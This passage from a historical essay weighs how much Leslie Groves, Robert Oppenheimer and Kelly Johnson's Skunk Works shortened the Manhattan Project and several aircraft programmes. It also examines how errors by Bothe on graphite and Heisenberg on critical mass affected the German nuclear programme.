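| Priority for supplies | AA-3 rating from 25 July | Power to give individual orders the top rating, AAA, from 26 September |
| Uranium ore | About 1,200 tons from the Belgian Congo stored in New York | Agreement to buy it on 18 September |
| Tennessee site | Survey under way | Decision to buy by 19 September |
| Plutonium plant | Possible site in Tennessee | DuPont engaged by December, Hanford approved in January 1943 |
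| Production methods | Four, in a report that Roosevelt approved in June | Three at full scale, with thermal diffusion added in June 1944 |

Wartime factories filled orders according to their priority ratings, and Groves won the power to give the top rating, AAA, to orders that needed it. He did not obtain AAA for the whole project, although people often say he did. According to the priorities volume of the official *Manhattan District History*, the project's general rating stayed at AA-3 until March 1943 and reached AA-1 only in July 1944, because officials did not want to draw attention to the project. The power over individual orders was probably almost as useful as a general AAA rating, since most supplies were not scarce enough to need AAA.

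According to bbnotes' *Book Summaries*, an anonymous digest of Groves's memoir, Groves got this power by threatening Donald Nelson, the head of the War Production Board, that he would recommend the government abandon the project. Not every officer would have tried that. In June, however, Roosevelt had approved a recommendation to give the most promising plants the highest priority once their plans were far enough advanced. A more patient officer could have cited that decision, or asked Bush to do so, and would probably have got the same result some weeks later.

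Acquiring the ore and the Tennessee site took little more than a decision, so Groves can hardly have contributed more than quick approval. A history of the Army's part in the project (Office of the Chief of Military History, 1985) covers priorities, materials and sites in the chapter before Groves takes command. A Belgian mining company had shipped the ore to New York in 1940, and Marshall's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, agreed to buy it the day after Groves's appointment.

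Groves moved to acquire the site within two days, according to Atomic Archive. A more cautious officer who waited until Fermi's first reactor worked on 2 December would have bought the land about ten weeks later, which is a reasonable upper limit on the time Groves saved there.

Groves made more difference by bringing in DuPont. He had built eight munitions plants with the company and knew its executives and engineers. Norris says Groves admired its planning method, in which every worker knew each day's task and somebody checked that it was done. Groves persuaded DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, to take on a plant whose purpose Groves could not fully explain. Norris also says Groves backed DuPont's larger reactor over the scientists' smaller one, so he is one of many people credited with the larger reactor's spare fuel channels.

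Another officer might also have chosen DuPont, since the Corps of Engineers had built dozens of munitions plants. But he might have taken longer to win over its reluctant directors, or tried another firm first. If either had cost two months, Hanford would have started two months late. The Chicago physicists, who quarrelled with DuPont, would have argued that they could have built the reactors sooner themselves.

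Groves deserves less credit for pursuing several production methods at once, because the report Roosevelt approved in June 1942 already listed four. His own contribution was to build on a huge scale before the research was complete. In October 1942 he asked scientists in Chicago how much uranium-235 or plutonium a bomb would need, and they told him their estimate might be wrong by a factor of ten either way. If their best guess had been 100 pounds, a plant making 100 pounds a month could have supplied anywhere from ten bombs a month to one every ten months.

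Groves was horrified but went ahead with the plants. Waiting for a firm figure would have taken months, and Norris says producing the necessary material determined when a bomb was ready. But the report Roosevelt approved had called for building the best plants "at the earliest practicable date", so a replacement would have had much the same instructions, though he might not have had the nerve to commit so much money on such poor estimates.

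In a memoir passage reprinted in Isegoria's *we made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his* (2025), Groves gave Bush and Conant the main credit for persuading Roosevelt to turn the research into a weapons programme. They had also noticed within three months that Marshall was too slow. If another slow officer had been appointed instead of Groves, they would presumably have asked for a replacement.

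### The late thermal-diffusion plant

The Army's plans for enriching uranium did not include thermal diffusion until 1944. In this method, a liquid uranium compound fills the narrow space between a hot pipe and a cold one. Molecules containing the lighter uranium-235 tend to move towards the hot pipe and rise with the warm liquid, so the liquid at the top becomes slightly richer in uranium-235.

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *S-50 Plant* recounts that the Navy had studied thermal diffusion for three years and was building a pilot plant in Philadelphia. By the spring of 1944, both of the Army's large uranium plants were in trouble. Philip Abelson, the physicist behind the Navy's work, sent word of his progress to Oppenheimer. The museum says Abelson was told to go to the balcony of a theatre, where a man would collect a one-page summary. The man was Captain Deak Parsons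 of Los Alamos.

Oppenheimer then urged Groves to build a plant, and Groves approved it in late June. The plant had 2,142 columns, each 48 feet high. Twenty-one firms turned down the work. Groves wanted the plant built in 90 days. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The S-50 Plant*, Ray Smith recounts a story that Groves cut the deadline to 80 days after the contractor said 90 was impossible.

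The plant enriched uranium only slightly. According to the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*, its product went to the gaseous-diffusion plant and then to the electromagnetic plant, which completed the separation. Abelson thought Congress had heard testimony that the plant shortened the war by seven days, at a cost of $25 million.

Thermal diffusion plausibly saved about seven days. Groves wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* on 23 April 1945 that the project was only then beginning to use the plants in combination. That left roughly 90 days to produce uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. If thermal diffusion raised output by 8% over that period, the plants would have needed about 97 days to produce the same amount without it.

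The estimate is still second-hand, and it assumes that the war would have lasted a week longer if the bomb had been ready a week later. It also reflects less well on Groves than it seems to, because the Navy had been working on thermal diffusion for years and an earlier decision would probably have saved more than a week. Groves acted very quickly once Oppenheimer recommended the method, but by then there was little time left for it to help.

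### How Oppenheimer ran Los Alamos

Groves chose Oppenheimer as director despite considerable opposition. Oppenheimer had no administrative experience and no Nobel Prize, and the physicist Isidor Rabi thought him "absolutely the most unlikely choice". *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?* (Thorpe and Shapin, 2000) collects many such doubts. Oppenheimer at first guessed that as few as six scientists, with support staff, might do the job. He later showed the physicist Samuel Allison a plan for a laboratory of a hundred people. Allison asked where the shipping clerks were, and Oppenheimer replied that they weren't going to ship anything. By June 1945 about 8,750 people lived at Los Alamos.

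Oppenheimer nearly ruined his own recruiting by agreeing with Groves that the senior scientists would become Army officers. He had already taken the physical examination for his own commission. Rabi and Robert Bacher, who were working on radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, refused to join as officers because they thought scientists had to be free to criticise their superiors. Oppenheimer warned Conant that many other physicists would stay away too, and Conant and Groves agreed to a civilian laboratory. Hans Bethe later said that without Rabi the project "would have been a mess". Oppenheimer contributed by giving up his own plan and arguing the physicists' case to Groves.

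Bethe proposed the laboratory's weekly colloquium in May 1943 and Edward Teller organised it, although the physicist Victor Weisskopf credited Oppenheimer with it. At the meetings, scientists heard about work in other parts of the laboratory. Groves objected to how much Oppenheimer had revealed at the first one, but Oppenheimer defended the meetings. The two men agreed to admit only people with scientific degrees, which excluded most of the technically trained soldiers.

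It is hard to say how much time the colloquium saved, because nobody ran a similar laboratory without such meetings. Groves believed that restricting information made people more efficient by making them "stick to their knitting", and he thought the colloquium mainly helped morale. Hawkins, who worked at the laboratory, also thought it helped morale. The argument for the meetings is that the groups' work was closely connected. For example, the discovery that reactor-made plutonium would not work in a gun changed the plans of chemists, gun designers and explosives experts at the same time.

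Oppenheimer responded to that discovery by reorganising the laboratory in August 1944, within weeks of abandoning the plutonium gun. He took people from existing divisions to form one for explosives, under George Kistiakowsky, and another for the physics of the implosion bomb, under Bacher. By July 1945 these two divisions employed almost 35% of the staff, and other divisions supported them. Thorpe and Shapin count about 2,200 staff in May 1945. About half were soldiers, so the Army deserves some of the credit for the laboratory's rapid growth that year.

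Any director would have had to turn to implosion that summer. Oppenheimer did it quickly, and few people could have saved more than another week or two. A director who hesitated, or let division heads protect their staff, could easily have lost a month or more.

Oppenheimer left much of the enforcement of deadlines to others. Parsons wanted a committee of "ruthless, brutal people" with the power to overcome opposition. In March 1945 Allison took charge of the Cowpuncher Committee, which kept the implosion work on schedule.

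### Bethe's testimony and the making of a leader

Bethe, who worked closely with Oppenheimer throughout, gave the most useful opinion on speed. After Oppenheimer's death, Bethe wrote that Los Alamos might have succeeded without him, but with more strain, less enthusiasm and less speed. His claim was more moderate than those of most admirers, and he did not say how much longer the work would have taken.

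Other colleagues described how Oppenheimer might have saved time. Bethe said that nobody else at the laboratory knew nearly as much about all of its work. Cyril Smith, who ran the metallurgical work, found that five minutes with Oppenheimer could put a problem in perspective. When metallurgists at one meeting could not agree on a container for melting plutonium, Oppenheimer listened and summed up the argument so clearly that the answer became obvious, though he did not supply it himself. Saving a few days on each of many such decisions could have added up to a lot of time.

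Some colleagues were not impressed by Oppenheimer. Seth Neddermeyer, who had started the implosion work, called him an intellectual snob, and Emilio Segrè thought his culture was mostly show. Rabi reminded Weisskopf that not everybody at Los Alamos had shared their excitement.

Thorpe and Shapin explain Oppenheimer's authority differently. They argue that his colleagues helped to create his charisma through their dealings with him, and they call it an "interactional accomplishment". Nobody was sure whether Los Alamos should work like an army post, a university or a factory. The physicists wanted it to be open and informal, and needed someone to defend that view against the military. They pushed Oppenheimer into this role and then admired him for filling it. When a security officer complained that a young soldier had sat on his desk, Oppenheimer answered that in this laboratory anybody could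 sit on anybody's desk. His colleagues did not blame him for the pressure of deadlines, because others enforced them.

If the physicists helped make Oppenheimer a leader because they needed one, they would have had the same reason to support another director, which weakens the case that he was indispensable. Their praise is also mostly retrospective. Thorpe and Shapin believe that no wartime documents discuss his leadership, and some tributes date from around 1954, when his friends were defending him against the loss of his security clearance.

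The physicists could give a director authority, but he also needed abilities of his own to lead them. Gregory Breit, who directed the early research on fast neutrons, resigned because of problems with his temperament and administrative ability. Oppenheimer, who took over from him, had a grasp of the whole subject that the physicists could not have given another director.

Shapin went further in a 2023 Harvard Gazette interview, *Closer look at 'father of atomic bomb'*, saying that Groves could easily have chosen another director and that it makes no sense to credit one person with the success of such a large project. He is right about the project as a whole, but one person could still have changed its finishing date by some months.

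### Anker's case for Groves

Peder Anker, a historian of science at New York University, argues in an opinion essay (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 21 July 2025) that Groves rather than Oppenheimer deserves the credit. He calls the official praise of Oppenheimer propaganda and says that historians and film-makers have repeated it ever since, even though engineers and chemists outnumbered physicists on the project.

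Anker also compares Oppenheimer's salary of $10,000 a year with the $26,400 earned by Roger Williams, who supervised DuPont's work. The difference is weak evidence of how much each man contributed, because companies generally paid executives more than universities paid professors. Neither the salaries nor the propaganda can show what another general would have done in Groves's place. Thorpe and Shapin cite a more relevant argument from Thomas Hughes, the historian of electrification, who pointed out that the Army engineers and several large American companies already knew how to manage enormous projects. This supports giving industrial management more credit than physics, but it also suggests that other capable people could have replaced Groves.

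### The divided German programme

Germany had no equivalent of Groves. Army Ordnance sponsored uranium research from 1939 but gave up control of most of it in 1942, when the Reich Research Council took over. Kurt Diebner's group continued under the Army, Werner Heisenberg led a separate one, and the Post Office paid for its own research. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), the government had little success in developing a coherent strategy, and the Germans were hardly closer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning.

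Divided control probably slowed the German reactor work. Diebner and Heisenberg competed for the same scarce uranium and heavy water, and a single director could have pooled them and insisted on the better arrangement of fuel. But Germany spent about a thousandth as much as the United States, and Allied attacks cut off its heavy water from Norway. By 1942 German officials doubted that a bomb could be ready in time for the war. Their doubts help to explain the poor organisation, since a government that expects no weapon has little reason to put a powerful general in charge. Without American funding, Germany would not have built a bomb even under a manager like Groves, and the comparison cannot show how the well-funded American project would have done without him.

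### How far others could have matched them

A capable replacement for Groves would have started with Roosevelt's support, almost unlimited money, uranium ore in New York and a promising site in Tennessee. He would probably have been slower to win over DuPont and to start building while the scientists were still unsure of their figures. This could plausibly have delayed the work by two to four months, or perhaps six if Bush and Conant had first had to remove another slow officer. Most of that delay would have carried through to the end of the project, because the Hiroshima bomb was held up by the supply of uranium and the plutonium for Trinity arrived with little time to spare. Norris is therefore probably right that the bomb would have been late without Groves, but probably wrong that he was indispensable.

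Oppenheimer's effect depends more on which bomb is considered. The uranium gun design was ready with months to spare, so a somewhat slower director might not have delayed the Hiroshima bomb at all, but the implosion design had almost no slack in its schedule.

Bacher was probably the best replacement for Oppenheimer already at Los Alamos. Teller called him a great administrator, and he had stood up to the Army before Oppenheimer did. He lacked Oppenheimer's range, but he would have had the same division heads to help him. A reasonable guess is that Trinity would have happened one to three months later under Bacher. The delay could have been much longer under someone like Breit, especially if leading physicists had refused to work for him. Groves also deserves credit for any time Oppenheimer saved, because he chose Oppenheimer against much advice.

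## Kelly Johnson's Skunk Works and small elite teams

Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, an engineer at the American aircraft company Lockheed, is famous for keeping his organisation small, whereas Groves and Oppenheimer ran organisations of thousands. In 1943 he picked a group to build a jet fighter in secret. According to Lockheed Martin's *The Skunk Works® Legacy*, the factory had no space, so the group worked in a rented circus tent next to a smelly plant. The group became the Skunk Works after one engineer answered the telephone with the name of a foul brewery in a comic strip.

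### How the group worked

Johnson wrote his practices down as 14 rules in the early 1950s. Libarynth's *The 14 Rules of Skunk Works (aka. "Kelly's Rules")* reproduces the first few from Lockheed's list. The manager should have practically complete control of the programme and report to a division president or higher. The customer and the contractor should each have a small project office, and the project should use only 10% to 25% as many people as a normal one. Other rules called for simple drawings, few reports and a customer who trusted the contractor and talked to it every day. The last rule, as Michigan Tech lists it, was that pay should not depend on the number of people supervised, which removed one reason for managers to enlarge their staff.

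The best account of the rules in practice is the CIA's official history (1992) of its U-2 spy plane, which the Skunk Works built in 1955. Johnson began with about 25 engineers and kept them within 50 feet of the assembly line. When the mechanics had a problem, the engineers gathered them around the drafting tables, pencilled a change onto the drawing and usually fixed it within hours. At the CIA, an official named Richard Bissell had his own staff for contracts, money and security, so Johnson rarely had to wait for the rest of the agency.

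Small teams need less coordination. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might have to consult each other, or 4,950 pairs for 100 people and 300 for 25. But 25 people have a quarter of the working hours. To finish sooner than the 100, they must cut more than three-quarters of the work or put in longer hours. Johnson's group went from 45 hours a week to 65 on the U-2, and the customer let it leave out much of what a military aircraft normally had to have.

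### From go-ahead to service

| Aircraft | Go-ahead | First flight | Service | Months to first flight | Further months to service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XP-80, later P-80 (fighter) | June 1943 | January 1944 | 1945 | 6½ | 12 to 24 |
| F-104 (fighter) | March 1953 | March 1954 | Early 1958 | 12 | About 47 |
| U-2 (spy plane) | November 1954 | August 1955 | June 1956 | 8 | 10½ |
| A-12 (spy plane) | January 1960 | April 1962 | May 1967 | 27 | 61 |
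| SR-71 (Air Force version of the A-12) | December 1962 | December 1964 | March 1968 | 24 | 39 |
| F-117 (stealth attack aircraft) | November 1978 | June 1981 | October 1983 | 31 | 28 |

For the spy planes, "service" means the first mission over foreign territory. This definition overstates the A-12's development time, because the plane was ready in late 1965 but the government didn't use it until about a year and a half later. Even so, it took three and a half years to get from first flight to readiness.

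The Skunk Works consistently reached first flight quickly, but only the U-2 entered service less than two years after go-ahead. The F-104 first flew with a substitute engine because its intended engine was still in development.

The A-12 had the same trouble on a larger scale. It was meant to fly at more than three times the speed of sound, and Pratt & Whitney's J58 engine had to work in conditions no jet engine had faced. In September 1961 the firm told Johnson that the engine would be overweight, underpowered and late. The A-12 made its first flights on weaker engines and did not fly with two J58s until January 1963. At around two and a half times the speed of sound, the aircraft's shock wave then disturbed the air entering the engines, and the engineers had to redesign the inlets. The first long flight at full speed took place in January 1965.

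Johnson could hurry his own engineers but not Pratt & Whitney's. The A-12 also lost its original purpose, which was to fly over the Soviet Union. According to the CIA, a new Soviet radar could track the plane, and by February 1964 the agency's director had given up hope of sending it there.

### The 143 days of the XP-80

Lockheed's best-known claim is that Johnson's team designed and built the XP-80 in 143 days, seven fewer than the Army allowed. The figure is accurate for the airframe, which the team started on 26 June 1943 and delivered to a desert airfield on 16 November. But Waid's *History in Two*, an Air Force account, dates the first flight to 8 January 1944, 196 days after the start. This Day in Aviation's *8 January 1944* gives the contract limit as 180 days to produce an aircraft ready to fly. Counted from the start of design, that limit would have expired about two weeks before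 the flight.

Part of the delay came from a mistake that the team's short lines of communication did not prevent, because the warning came from outside the team. Coletti's Combat Aircraft, an enthusiast's site, says the British engineer who delivered the engine warned that the metal of the air ducts was too thin, but the Americans ignored him. At full throttle both ducts collapsed, and the engine sucked them in and was wrecked.

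Wikiwand's *Lockheed P-80 Shooting Star* credits the work to 128 engineers, but Coletti's site lists just over 130 people on the whole project. So the 128 probably includes the mechanics, and the design staff was much smaller.

Johnson's team built on earlier work. Lockheed had already studied a jet fighter, the L-133, which the Army had turned down. The Army gave the job to Bell Aircraft, whose P-59 flew in October 1942 but performed poorly, so Johnson could learn from its shortcomings. He also designed the XP-80 around a British de Havilland engine that was already running. Lockheed then enlarged the aircraft for a more powerful American engine, and this version first flew in June 1944 and went into production. The P-80 reached squadrons in 1945, too late to fight in the Second World War, so the 143-day project produced a prototype sooner but did not affect the war.

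### What Johnson was given for the U-2

The U-2 is better evidence for Johnson, because another company was building an aircraft for the same purpose. In 1953 the Air Force asked for an aircraft that could photograph the Soviet Union from 70,000 feet, above the reach of Soviet fighters. It chose Bell's X-16 and signed a contract for 28 in September 1954. Bell did not expect to finish a prototype before the spring of 1956, at least 18 months later. Johnson promised to fly the U-2 in eight months and met that deadline.

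If Bell had kept to its schedule and then taken as long as Lockheed to prepare for missions, the X-16 would have been ready between January and April 1957, which puts Johnson's lead at seven to ten months. Bell might have needed less testing, though, because the U-2's first engines tended to cut out at high altitude, and there weren't enough of the better model until the spring of 1956, when the X-16 would just have been starting to fly.

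The U-2's seven-month lead was a large part of its expected useful life over the Soviet Union, which officials put at only 18 months to two years, according to *The Oxcart Story*. By 10 July 1956 the plane had made eight flights over Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union. The Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100 of its new heavy bombers, but the photographs showed none at the nine bases they covered, and the White House used this evidence to refuse requests for more American bombers.

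Johnson owed much of this speed to what other people gave him or let him leave out. He based his first design on the fuselage of his own F-104 and borrowed the idea of long, bolted-on wings from gliders. The Air Force supplied engines that were already in production, diverting some from a shipment meant for tanker aircraft. James Baker, the Harvard astronomer who designed the lenses, needed almost a year to develop a new camera, so he adapted an existing one to be ready in time.

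Looser requirements helped just as much. Military rules called for an airframe that could withstand 5.33 times the force of gravity, but Johnson designed for 2.5. A rival proposal shows how the full requirements could reduce an aircraft's maximum altitude. In 1951 an Air Force officer, Richard Leghorn, proposed a lightened version of a British bomber, the Canberra, which he calculated could reach 67,000 feet. His superiors sent the idea on for funding, but a separate Air Force office that had to approve all new reconnaissance designs insisted on armour and a combat-strength frame. The resulting aircraft, completed in 1955, could reach only 64,000 feet.

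The CIA paid from a secret fund that needed no vouchers, and Bissell posted a cheque to Johnson's home before the formal contract was signed. The contract specified the aircraft's performance but not how Lockheed should build it. The National Security Archive puts the final price at just under $19 million for 20 aircraft, below budget.

Getting approval for the aircraft took as long as building it. Johnson submitted his design in March 1954. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, walked out of a briefing on it and called it a waste of his time, and the Air Force rejected it in June. The inventor Edwin Land and James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took it to President Eisenhower in November. If they had won approval in April instead, they could have saved about as much time as Johnson did by building quickly.

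### Whether others were as fast

During the Second World War, other companies matched Johnson's speed without his rules. North American Aviation designed the P-51 Mustang for the British under a contract of late May 1940. It completed the airframe about 100 days later, and the aircraft flew on 26 October, about 150 days after the contract. Like Johnson, the company used an existing engine. Its designers faced fewer unknowns because they were building a propeller aircraft, but the P-51 flew sooner after its contract than the XP-80 did after design began.

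Germany's He 162 jet fighter took even less time. The Air Ministry asked for a cheap jet fighter in September 1944, and Heinkel's prototype flew on 6 December, less than three months later. Heinkel had already been working on a similar design, and the aircraft used a BMW engine. Four days after the first flight, the glue in the prototype's wooden wing failed and the aircraft broke up in the air, killing the pilot. A few He 162s fought in the last weeks of the war.

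| Aircraft | Start to first flight | Start to first combat |
|---|---|---|
| P-51 | 5 months | 2 years |
| He 162 | Under 3 months | About 7 months |
| XP-80 | 6½ months | None in the Second World War |

The P-51 took another year and a half to become the long-range escort people remember, because it first needed a different engine, the Rolls-Royce Merlin.

Wartime urgency and simple aircraft explain much of how quickly the XP-80 was developed, though perhaps not all. Bell had taken about a year to fly the P-59, and de Havilland took more than a year to fly the Vampire, which had the same engine as the XP-80. Both companies started earlier, when engineers knew less about jets. Johnson's group may have been a few months faster than an average company would have been in 1943. The gap in development time between the U-2 and the X-16 is more impressive because Lockheed and Bell were both working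 in peacetime and needed the same engine.

The F-117 suggests that the Skunk Works could work quickly without Johnson, and even against his judgement. He had retired as its head in 1975, and Ben Rich ran the stealth programme. When Johnson saw the shape of the first test aircraft, he told Rich "That'll never fly", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth*. It flew in 1977, and the F-117 entered service five years after its contract. But Lockheed had also won the competition with an insight its rivals lacked. The F-117 Stealth Fighter Association's *F-117 Development* says that only Lockheed had a computer model that could predict how an aircraft would look on radar. A small team might have built an ordinary design just as quickly, but with no benefit.

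### Cancelled and failed projects

Lists of Skunk Works aircraft usually leave out the projects that failed or were cancelled. In 1956 the Air Force hired the group to design a spy plane fueled by liquid hydrogen. Johnson concluded that it could not fly far enough, and the project ended without an aircraft. The Air Force considered buying up to 100 of the YF-12A, a fighter version of the A-12, but the Secretary of Defense cancelled it to save money after Lockheed had built three. Another version of the A-12 carried a pilotless aircraft, the D-21, on its back. A failed launch in 1966 destroyed the carrier aircraft and killed one of its crew. Bombers later launched D-21s on four missions over China, none of which produced usable photographs.

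The record after Johnson is mixed too. The DarkStar, a pilotless spy plane, first flew in March 1996 and crashed on its second flight a month later. The Pentagon cancelled it in 1999.

The team wasn't necessarily slow on any of these projects. Johnson probably saved money by recognising early that the hydrogen aircraft would not work. But the failures reduce the method's average benefit, because delivering a prototype a year early saves no time if the system never enters service.

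### Why later aircraft took longer

*An Analysis of Weapon System Acquisition Schedules* (Drezner and Smith, 1990), a RAND study of American weapon programmes, found that development had apparently lengthened over the decades, though it varied widely within each decade, and that no single reform would shorten it. The study also found no strong link between how short a programme's planned schedule was and how well the programme kept to it. An ambitious plan is therefore not bound to fail, but it will not make a programme fast either. Among programmes that entered service between the late 1980s and the mid-2010s, the median time from start to initial service stayed at about eight years, so the lengthening seems to have stopped.

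Many causes of delay are beyond a designer's control. An Air Force study described by Air & Space Forces Magazine attributed delays partly to optimistic budgets, which forced the service to buy fewer aircraft over more years. Other causes were late changes to requirements and growing involvement by the Pentagon and Congress. Secrecy protected the U-2 and the F-117 from many of these problems. A small team on an ordinary programme would have worked just as efficiently but still had to wait for the next year's funding.

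In *Application of F-117 Acquisition Strategy to Other Programs*, the RAND researchers Smith, Shulman and Leonard (1996) asked how much of the Skunk Works method other programmes could use. They thought the circumstances of the F-117 were unlikely to recur on many programmes, but recommended copying two features, more authority for the programme office and very few performance requirements in the contract. Both need trust between government and contractor, and many of the existing controls had been introduced because that trust was lacking. Johnson's largest personal contribution may have been the trust he earned. Officials who had seen him deliver on time and under budget had a reason to let him start on a handshake, and a rival could copy his rules without having his record. Johnson complained in *Managing Lockheed's Skunk Works* that "very seldom has the formula been followed".

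Complexity also limits how much time a small team can save. *Lessons Learned from the F/A-22 and F/A-18 E/F Development Programs* (Younossi, Stem and colleagues, 2005) recommended a stable, experienced team, which fits Johnson's approach, but also warned against developing new technology at the same time as the aircraft. The F/A-18E/F was an enlarged version of an existing fighter and arrived on time. The F-22, which Lockheed Martin counts among the Skunk Works' achievements, combined stealth with new engines and electronics. Its prototype flew in 1990, four years after the contract, but the aircraft entered service only in December 2005. Most of those 19 years came after the prototype stage, where the Skunk Works had been fastest.

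The most recent test is the X-59, a research aircraft meant to fly faster than sound without a loud boom. NASA gave the Skunk Works the contract in April 2018 and expected a first flight in 2021. Like the XP-80, it was a single aircraft with one pilot and an existing engine, and its landing gear came from the F-16 fighter. It first flew on 28 October 2025, seven and a half years after the contract. The pandemic caused some of the delay, and modern safety reviews and flight software require work that Johnson did not face in 1943. Lockheed Martin says the group still uses his 14 rules, but on the X-59 it did not match even his speed to first flight.

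## Errors by eminent scientists that cost time

Kelly Johnson wrongly told Ben Rich that the first stealth aircraft would never fly, but his mistake did not delay Lockheed because he had already retired. If he had still been running the Skunk Works, he might have stopped the project.

An error delays a project if it affects a step on the critical path, the person who makes it has the authority to stop or redirect the work, and nobody checks the result in time. The delay lasts from the wrong decision until somebody corrects it, minus any slack in the schedule. To blame one person, a historian also has to show that a replacement would have judged better. Griffith's doubts about Whittle's engine and the low priority Parsons gave implosion therefore look less like personal failings, since most people in their positions would probably have made the same judgments.

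### Bothe and German graphite

In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) reworked the physicist Walther Bothe's graphite experiment from the original reports and found that air gaps between the blocks had made no noticeable difference. Heisenberg had said in 1967 that the air spoiled the result. The usual story, which Reed gives, comes partly from him and holds that one bad measurement by Bothe turned the German reactor programme away from graphite.

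In January 1941 Bothe and Peter Jensen built a sphere 110 centimetres across from the purest graphite Siemens made in quantity. They measured how far slow neutrons spread through it before being absorbed. Heisenberg's theory predicted 61 centimetres, but they got 36. Absorption varies inversely with the square of this distance, so the graphite absorbed nearly three times as much as predicted. They expressed this as a cross-section of 9.2 millibarns per atom.

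Bothe then tried to determine how much of the neutron absorption came from the carbon and how much from impurities. He burned 3.6 kilograms of graphite and tested the 3.3 grams of ash, which accounted for only 1.7 millibarns, so he attributed the other 7.5 to the carbon. A colleague had calculated that a carbon pile would stop multiplying neutrons if carbon's absorption reached 7.8 millibarns, and Bothe concluded that even carbon free of minerals was hardly usable.

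The true figure for carbon is about 3.2 millibarns. Most of the difference came from boron, which had escaped as vapour when the graphite burned. Boron absorbs slow neutrons about 200,000 times as readily as carbon, so the seven boron atoms per million in the Siemens graphite absorbed more than all the carbon did. Wilhelm Hanle, another German physicist, detected the boron in April 1941 by examining the light from vaporised graphite, and suggested that some had evaporated during Bothe's test. Bothe apparently never received this result directly, because the Army circulated reports only to those it thought needed them.

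Fermi ran into the same puzzle that month. He burned graphite from the Speer Carbon company to check a boron measurement by Herbert MacPherson, a physicist at National Carbon. The ash absorbed less than half as many neutrons as MacPherson's figure implied. Szilard suspected that boron had evaporated. MacPherson thought any loss would be small, but Szilard kept pressing the manufacturers.

The following winter, two American physicists visited Speer, which used an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. At their request, the company left out materials that introduced impurities, although this halved its yield. In May 1942 a pile of the new graphite reached a reproduction factor of 0.995, just short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. National Carbon then made still purer graphite by heating it to about 3,000°C for twice as long as usual, and it washed its workers' clothes in boron-free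 soap.

| Graphite | Neutron absorption, corrected by Park and colleagues (millibarns per atom) |
|---|---|
| Siemens, as Bothe used | 7.7 |
| Ordinary American (AGX) | 5.5 |
| Speer, from the purer coke | 4.5 |
| National Carbon's reactor grade (AGOT) | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 |

Attention to impurities helped the Americans avoid Bothe's conclusion, but they also had better material. Park and colleagues point out that the Germans tested for boron too, and that choosing the right coke improved American graphite more than purifying the graphite did. German imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940. The Speer company had found its purer coke while trying to make electrodes that conducted better, not while looking for graphite low in boron. The physicists still deserve some credit for visiting the company and suggesting improvements, but the same persistence would have achieved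 much less in Germany.

The Americans were also lucky in their measurements. In April 1940 Fermi measured the neutron absorption cross-section of commercial graphite as 3.0 millibarns, when it was really over 5. His mistake made graphite look promising, and an accurate measurement might have discouraged him. French physicists tested graphite in late 1939 and apparently found it unsuitable, so another German in Bothe's place could easily have rejected it too.

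German officials also knew about the boron when they made their decision. The Army's review of February 1942 said that pure carbon probably absorbed less than Bothe had found, but that nobody could make purer graphite in practice. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, argue, however, that choosing heavy water delayed the project by two years and was not scientifically necessary. They cite a 1947 letter in which a Siemens manager told Heisenberg that the firm could have supplied purer graphite. The letter is weak evidence because the manager may have been thinking of extra heating, which removes metals but leaves boron behind.

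Popp and de Klerk are more persuasive about a check on carbon that nobody completed. In the spring of 1940 the chemist Paul Harteck borrowed 15 tonnes of dry ice (frozen carbon dioxide) to use as a moderator. He needed at least 12 tonnes of uranium oxide for a chain reaction but received 185 kilograms, and the experiment failed. A larger test might have shown that carbon itself was not the problem. Two years is therefore a reasonable upper limit on the delay to a German chain reaction, and the actual delay was probably much shorter.

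### Heisenberg's estimates of critical mass

On 6 August 1945 Heisenberg was a prisoner at Farm Hall, an English country house where British intelligence secretly recorded ten German scientists. When he heard about Hiroshima, he said he could not believe that the Americans had obtained two tons of uranium-235.

Heisenberg explained his reasoning to Otto Hahn. A bomb must split about 2⁸⁰ nuclei, or half a kilogram of uranium, which takes 80 doublings of the number of neutrons. A neutron that takes 80 steps of 6 centimetres in random directions typically ends up √80 × 6, or about 54, centimetres from its starting point. Heisenberg took this distance as the radius the bomb would need. A uranium sphere of that size would weigh about 12 tonnes, even more than he had said.

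Heisenberg mistakenly assumed that the whole chain of neutrons had to stay inside the uranium. The reaction grows as long as each generation of neutrons is larger than the last, even if many escape. Eight days later, he presented a much better theory in a lecture to the other prisoners and gave a critical radius of 6.2 centimetres, which corresponds to about 19 kilograms of uranium.

The historian Paul Lawrence Rose argued that Heisenberg had believed since 1940 that a bomb would need tons of uranium, and that this belief had prevented Germany from building one. Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present to the German Military*, reexamined Heisenberg's wartime report and found no critical mass for a bomb in it. They say Rose misread a ratio of the neutrons escaping from a reactor to those entering it from an outside source, taking the second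 number to mean neutrons produced inside the uranium.

Other evidence suggests that Heisenberg had a better estimate during the war. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Gottstein, 2016) cites an Army estimate of 10 to 100 kilograms from early 1942, which historians think came from Heisenberg. Hahn also remembered him saying 50 kilograms. Meyer thought Heisenberg gave the larger figure at Farm Hall to hide what he knew, while Gottstein thinks he had simply forgotten. Gottstein worked at Heisenberg's institute for twenty years and is generous to him, but forgetting a rough guess is the simpler explanation. Popp and de Klerk think his confusion at Farm Hall shows that he had never done the calculation properly.

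The 1942 estimate of the critical mass matters most, because it gave the German government roughly the right figure when it was deciding what to do. In June 1942, German scientists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take at least three to five years with the resources available, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Heimlich aufgezeichnete Unterhaltungen deutscher Kernphysiker auf Farm Hall (6./7. August 1945)*. Heisenberg's errors probably caused no delay, because knowing the exact critical mass would not have given Germany the separation plants it lacked.

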